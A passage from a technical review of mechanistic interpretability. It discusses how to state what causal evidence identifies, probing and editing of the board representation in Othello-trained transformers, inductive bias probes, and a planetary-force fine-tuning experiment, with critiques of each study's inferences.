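The paper associates underspecification mainly with probes and other predictive methods, and overdetermination with causal ones. Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that a causal method can have both problems. Their nonlinear maps succeeded on random networks because the class of permitted maps was too large, and more swaps of the same kind wouldn't necessarily have exposed this.

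### Stating what the evidence identifies

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers specify three things for every interpretability claim: the quantity they estimate, the interventions they consider, and the equivalence class of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For part of speech in BERT, the quantity would be the drop in word-prediction accuracy when linearly readable part-of-speech information is removed from the last layer, and the interventions would be linear projections at that layer. The equivalence class would include explanations in which BERT uses part of speech itself and explanations in which it uses some correlate that the same projections remove.

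A pilot study compared the language of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. The study doesn't treat all of these as errors, since a verb such as "encodes" may be only a convention of the field.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether ten papers stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. An interchange experiment, for example, assumes that the search for an alignment has found a real correspondence and not an artefact of the optimisation. None of the papers had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four didn't mention them. Five supported a causal claim with a measure of success, such as a high alignment score, without explaining why that measure would identify the cause.

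Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the figures don't estimate how common the practice is. A larger audit found no such section in any of 30 papers, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue. An abstract is unlikely to show whether a paper has a dedicated section, so this result is almost uninformative. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper had disclosed any assumptions. The proposal doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu borrow it from econometrics, where authors customarily state the assumptions behind a causal estimate so that others can challenge them. They also ask authors to test at least one assumption and say what would follow if it failed.

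According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2025) would judge interpretability methods by their results on well-chosen practical tasks, whether or not the methods recover a unique internal variable. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports wider use of a method only if the test rules out explanations that would succeed there but fail elsewhere. For example, probes built on sparse autoencoders have done well on their original data but failed when the data changed.

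The two positions conflict less when the intended use is specific. Joshi and colleagues themselves suggest that different uses need different degrees of identification. A linear classifier can work equally well on any invertible linear transformation of a representation, while editing a single piece of stored knowledge requires finding the individual component that holds it. Any steering vector will do for making replies politer if it works in tests that resemble the prompts the model will receive. But deleting a direction to stop a model from acting on a variable requires knowing that the model has no second copy of that variable, and good behaviour on the tested prompts can't establish that.

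## Whether the model generalises by the decoded variable

Deleting or swapping a variable tests whether a model uses it for the task it already performs. The model might still ignore that variable when learning a new task. Results from models of the board game Othello seem to conflict. Editing a model's internal representation of the board changes its moves as the rules predict, yet similar models seem to make poor use of that representation when they learn something new.

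### Reading the board

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no information about the board or the rules. After training, the model's top-ranked move was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93% before training. The rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training games, so the model wasn't simply recalling games.

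Li and colleagues then trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, a linear probe was right 79.6% of the time, not much better than the 73.3% it reached on a random network. A nonlinear probe reached 98.3%, against 74.6% on a random network. They concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model but labelled the squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe got 99.6% of squares right. "Black" and "mine" mean the same thing on black's turns, so a linear colour probe trained only on those turns would have been almost perfect on them but would have got nearly every disc wrong on white's turns. The apparent nonlinearity came from using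 one set of colour labels for both players' turns.

Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers risk "projecting our preconceptions" when they choose what to probe for. They imagine a model that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. In the Othello model, some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, which is separate evidence that the model codes the board relative to the current player.

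The random-network baseline in this second study is too weak to be useful. It scored about 35%, whereas always guessing "empty" was right 53% of the time in Li and colleagues' data. Garg calculated a text-only floor of 81%, which is a fairer comparison, and the linear probe clearly beats it.

### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the model uses the board by adjusting its activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the model's highest-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced them from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model can't have learned the right moves for those boards by memorising examples.

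Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a single vector at each layer, in the direction that the linear probe reads. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. This simpler edit gives stronger evidence about how the model works, because the direction for a given square is the same in every game, while the moves that become legal depend on the rest of the board. The vector can't contain the new list of legal moves, so later layers must combine the edited square with the others. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the model seems to form and use this representation of the board about halfway through its layers.

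The model uses more than the board to find its moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler cues, such as which squares are empty and their surroundings, may be enough when few squares remain. Edits to the model's internal board still worked in this part of the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model may combine several methods.

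Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for such methods in individual neurons. They used decision trees with at most four yes-or-no questions about the position and the last move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer, a tree predicted the neuron's activity with an $R^2$ above 0.7. The researchers then switched off the neurons whose rules matched one particular pattern of discs that makes a move legal. For non-central squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, and in 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but other parts of the model usually keep the move's probability from falling that far.

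### What counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that covers this case. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ the input that it produces, and $f_1$ the part of the network up to some layer. That layer contains a world model if

$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) = \varphi(w)$$

where $\varphi$ is a simple description of the world and $g$ is a simple function, such as a linear probe. In Othello, $\varphi(w)$ is the board. The equation alone requires little more than decodability, so they add three conditions to exclude trivial cases:

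- *Learned.* No equally simple function of the input gives the same description.
- *Emergent.* No simple function of the network's output gives it either.
- *Causal.* The description determines at least some aspect of the output.

The first condition excludes part of the Othello board. A square stays occupied once someone plays on it, so a linear function of the moves already determines which squares are empty. A disc's owner is harder to find because it depends on the flips. The board is also emergent, since many different boards have the same legal moves. The edits show that the board is causal, though only approximately, because the model also uses other methods. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept approximate cases and describe the Othello model as having a world model alongside brittle heuristics.

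Their definition covers how a network works but not how it would learn another task, so a model that meets every condition could still generalise from new examples based on something other than the board.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this directly. They take a trained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further, on a small dataset whose labels depend only on the state. They repeat this with many sets of labels and examine how each fine-tuned model labels new inputs. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the state that an input $x$ leads to, and $m_D(x)$ the model's prediction after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two measures are

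$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x) = \varphi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = \Pr\big[m_D(x) \ne m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x) \ne \varphi(x')\big]$$

R-IB, for "respecting state", is high if inputs with the same state get the same label. D-IB, for "distinguishing state", is high if inputs with different states often get different labels.

Suppose a walker starts at the left end of a line of five positions and receives the commands "left", "right" and "stay". The inputs "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to position 2, while "right, right" and "right, right, stay" both lead to position 3. In each dataset, a separate coin toss gives each position a label of 0 or 1. The table compares three imaginary learners. Each gives the same label to inputs that share the property in the first column, and labels inputs that don't share it independently of each other.

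| Learner generalises by | Same label for the same position | Different labels for different positions | Rescaled R-IB | Rescaled D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Last command | 50% | 37.5% | 0 | 0.75 |
| Legal next commands | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

Even an ideal learner gives different positions different labels only half the time, because the labels are coin tosses. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the measures so that a perfect score is 1, as in the last two columns. The learner that relies on legal next commands can't distinguish the two positions, because the walker can move left, move right or stay from either one.

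The measures depend only on whether two states are the same, so it doesn't matter whether a researcher describes Othello discs by colour or by owner. This is an advantage over an ordinary probe.

Vafa and colleagues applied the method to five architectures, using 100 datasets of 100 examples each. After training, the models' top predictions were always legal on the five-position line and legal at least 99% of the time in Othello. Each cell in the table gives R-IB and then D-IB. The untrained networks had random weights before fine-tuning.

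| Architecture | Line, trained | Othello, untrained | Othello, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57, 0.80 | 0.23, 0.99 | 0.63, 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78, 0.92 | 0.44, 0.68 | 0.56, 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48, 0.68 | 0.71, 0.84 | 0.70, 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57, 0.87 | 0.30, 0.93 | 0.68, 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62, 0.86 | 0.47, 0.90 | 0.65, 0.69 |

Most of the trained models score well below 1, even on the line. For the transformer, training on Othello left R-IB almost unchanged and lowered D-IB. Taken at face value, these scores mean that a random network generalised by the board better than one trained on 20 million games.

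### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group boards by their legal next moves. For the trained transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. D-IB was lower for pairs with the same legal moves in every architecture, both in Othello and on the line. When they fine-tuned models to output the whole board, the output boards often had wrong discs but the right legal moves. Rofin and colleagues found that probes are less accurate on squares that don't affect the next move, which fits this explanation.

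However, similarity between states could produce the same difference in D-IB. On the line of five, positions 2, 3 and 4 have the same legal commands. Pairs of these positions are 1.3 steps apart on average, while pairs with different legal commands are 2.3 steps apart. A learner that tended to give nearby positions the same label would therefore seem to group positions by legal commands. Boards with the same legal moves may also look more alike than other pairs of boards. The grouping is also far from complete, since the transformer scored 0.46 on boards with the same legal moves, and a transformer that ignored everything except legal moves would score 0.

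The errors in the predicted boards are also compatible with an accurate internal board. Nanda and colleagues' probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, but if its errors were independent, it would get all 64 squares right only 77% of the time.

### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues' other main experiment used 10 million simulated solar systems. A transformer trained on them predicted the positions of planets in new systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

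$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance. When they gave it the force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, its predictions for the other points were poor.

In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the transformer on thousands of systems and described its predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and none resembled Newton's law. For comparison, they made predictions by averaging the forces in the two most similar known states, using the true masses, distances and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from these predictions every time.

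Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples were drawn at random from the predictions of a single fine-tuned model, whose weights didn't change between them. The formulas more probably differ because the search is unstable when the predictions are poor. The double cosine, for instance, stays between 0.54 and 1 whatever the mass.

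Part of the larger task was also impossible to learn from orbits alone. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass had almost no effect on its orbit, because the simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another and their suns were so heavy. In Jin and Rinard's terms, the mass is nearly free, but the comparison method received it as an input. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data.

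The missing masses don't explain all the failures. In the experiment on our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the planet's mass. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion around each other should reveal both masses, and the resulting force law was $F \propto m_1 / e^{r}$. So there is good evidence that these models didn't learn to predict forces well. But predicting positions doesn't require forces, as Kepler showed by describing planetary orbits before Newton explained them.

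### Absent, unused or hard to reach

Poor scores after fine-tuning could mean that the state is absent from the model, that the model doesn't use it, or that fine-tuning doesn't use it. In Othello, the linear probes are evidence against the first explanation, and the edits are evidence against the second, at least for predicting moves. The probe and edit results came from a smaller transformer than the one Vafa and colleagues used, but both models learned from 20 million synthetic games.

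Vafa and colleagues' own transfer tests also suggest that the board was available to the transformer trained on Othello. They fine-tuned models on three questions about the board, such as whether black or white had more discs. On that question, the Othello-trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started with random weights. The Othello-trained transformer also did better on the other two questions. Training on the game therefore helped it answer questions about the board, although the inductive bias probe showed no improvement.

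The paper reports that models with better inductive bias scores transferred better, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. It gives only the sizes of these correlations, not their signs. Recalculating them from the published tables gives the same sizes, but higher scores go with lower accuracy. The summary score is R-IB divided by (1 − D-IB), which becomes very large when predictions are close to random. The untrained RNN scores about 23, while the other nine models score between 1.4 and 4.5. The correlations therefore don't support using this score to predict transfer.

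D-IB can also understate how much a model uses the board. For example, a learner that sees only the 64 squares and fits a linear rule to 100 labelled boards will usually give the same label to two boards that differ in only a few squares, which lowers its D-IB. Such similar boards were common in this test because all the inputs came from different orderings of moves that lead to one ten-move position.

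R-IB doesn't have this problem, since the same learner would score 1. The transformer's 0.70 is therefore better evidence that the fine-tuned model relies on something besides the board, perhaps the order of the moves. Rescaled as in the walker example, that score means it gave different labels to about 15% of pairs of move sequences that reached the same board. The score also depends on the number of fine-tuning examples. The transformer's R-IB was 0.86 with 10 examples, 0.70 with 100 and 0.58 with 500.

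A model can represent and use a variable without relying on it after fine-tuning. Suppose a network stores the board in activations ten times smaller than those that store the last move. Probing and editing would both work, because a probe with enough examples can compensate with larger weights, and so can the network's own later layers. Now suppose fine-tuning adds a new output layer whose weights start at zero. The first training step changes each weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies. If the board and the last move predict the new labels equally well, the board's weights will be ten times smaller than the last move's. Because those weights also multiply activations that are ten times smaller, the board will have only a hundredth of the last move's effect on the new prediction.

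Interchange interventions on the fine-tuned models could test this explanation. If swapping the board representation between two games changed the new label as the fine-tuning task required, the fine-tuned model would be using the board for that task. If the label stayed the same but the model's original move predictions changed, the model would still have a usable board representation but not use it for the new task.

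### Other architectures and other rules

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model had an error rate below 0.1%. They then looked for linear maps between the models' representations. Using paired examples from the synthetic games, they found an average similarity of between 74% and 93% after mapping. They regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes provided.

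But the models in this comparison had learned from only 20,000 games, and between 27% and 38% of their moves on the synthetic games were illegal, so whatever they shared can't have been a reliable representation of the board. Fitting a map also raises similarity by itself. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), another Othello study, found that even random vectors reached a similarity of 0.68 after alignment.

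Chawla and colleagues trained transformers on mixtures of Othello games with different rules. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the outermost two discs in a trapped row flip. In another, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs. When the researchers edited the model's representation of the board during a game of either variant, directions from a probe trained on ordinary Othello worked nearly as well as directions from a probe trained on that variant. The model had therefore reused much of the same board representation under different rules. Both sets of rules were in its training data, so this doesn't show that it could use that representation with rules it had never encountered.

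Many sequences of moves are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. Probes could read both boards from the model while both games remained plausible. Chawla and colleagues also found a small circuit that helps determine which rules the model follows. Of the probability the model gave to moves legal in only one of the two games, a share of 0.48 went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Steering the circuit one way raised this share to 0.68, and steering it the other lowered it to 0.01.

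The model tracked both boards less well when one game was very improbable. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal under the ordinary rules at the tenth move. On sequences that fit both games, a probe in the fifth layer read the ordinary board with 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Steering the second layer towards DelFlank raised accuracy on the DelFlank board to 77%, so the model could compute more of that board than it normally did.
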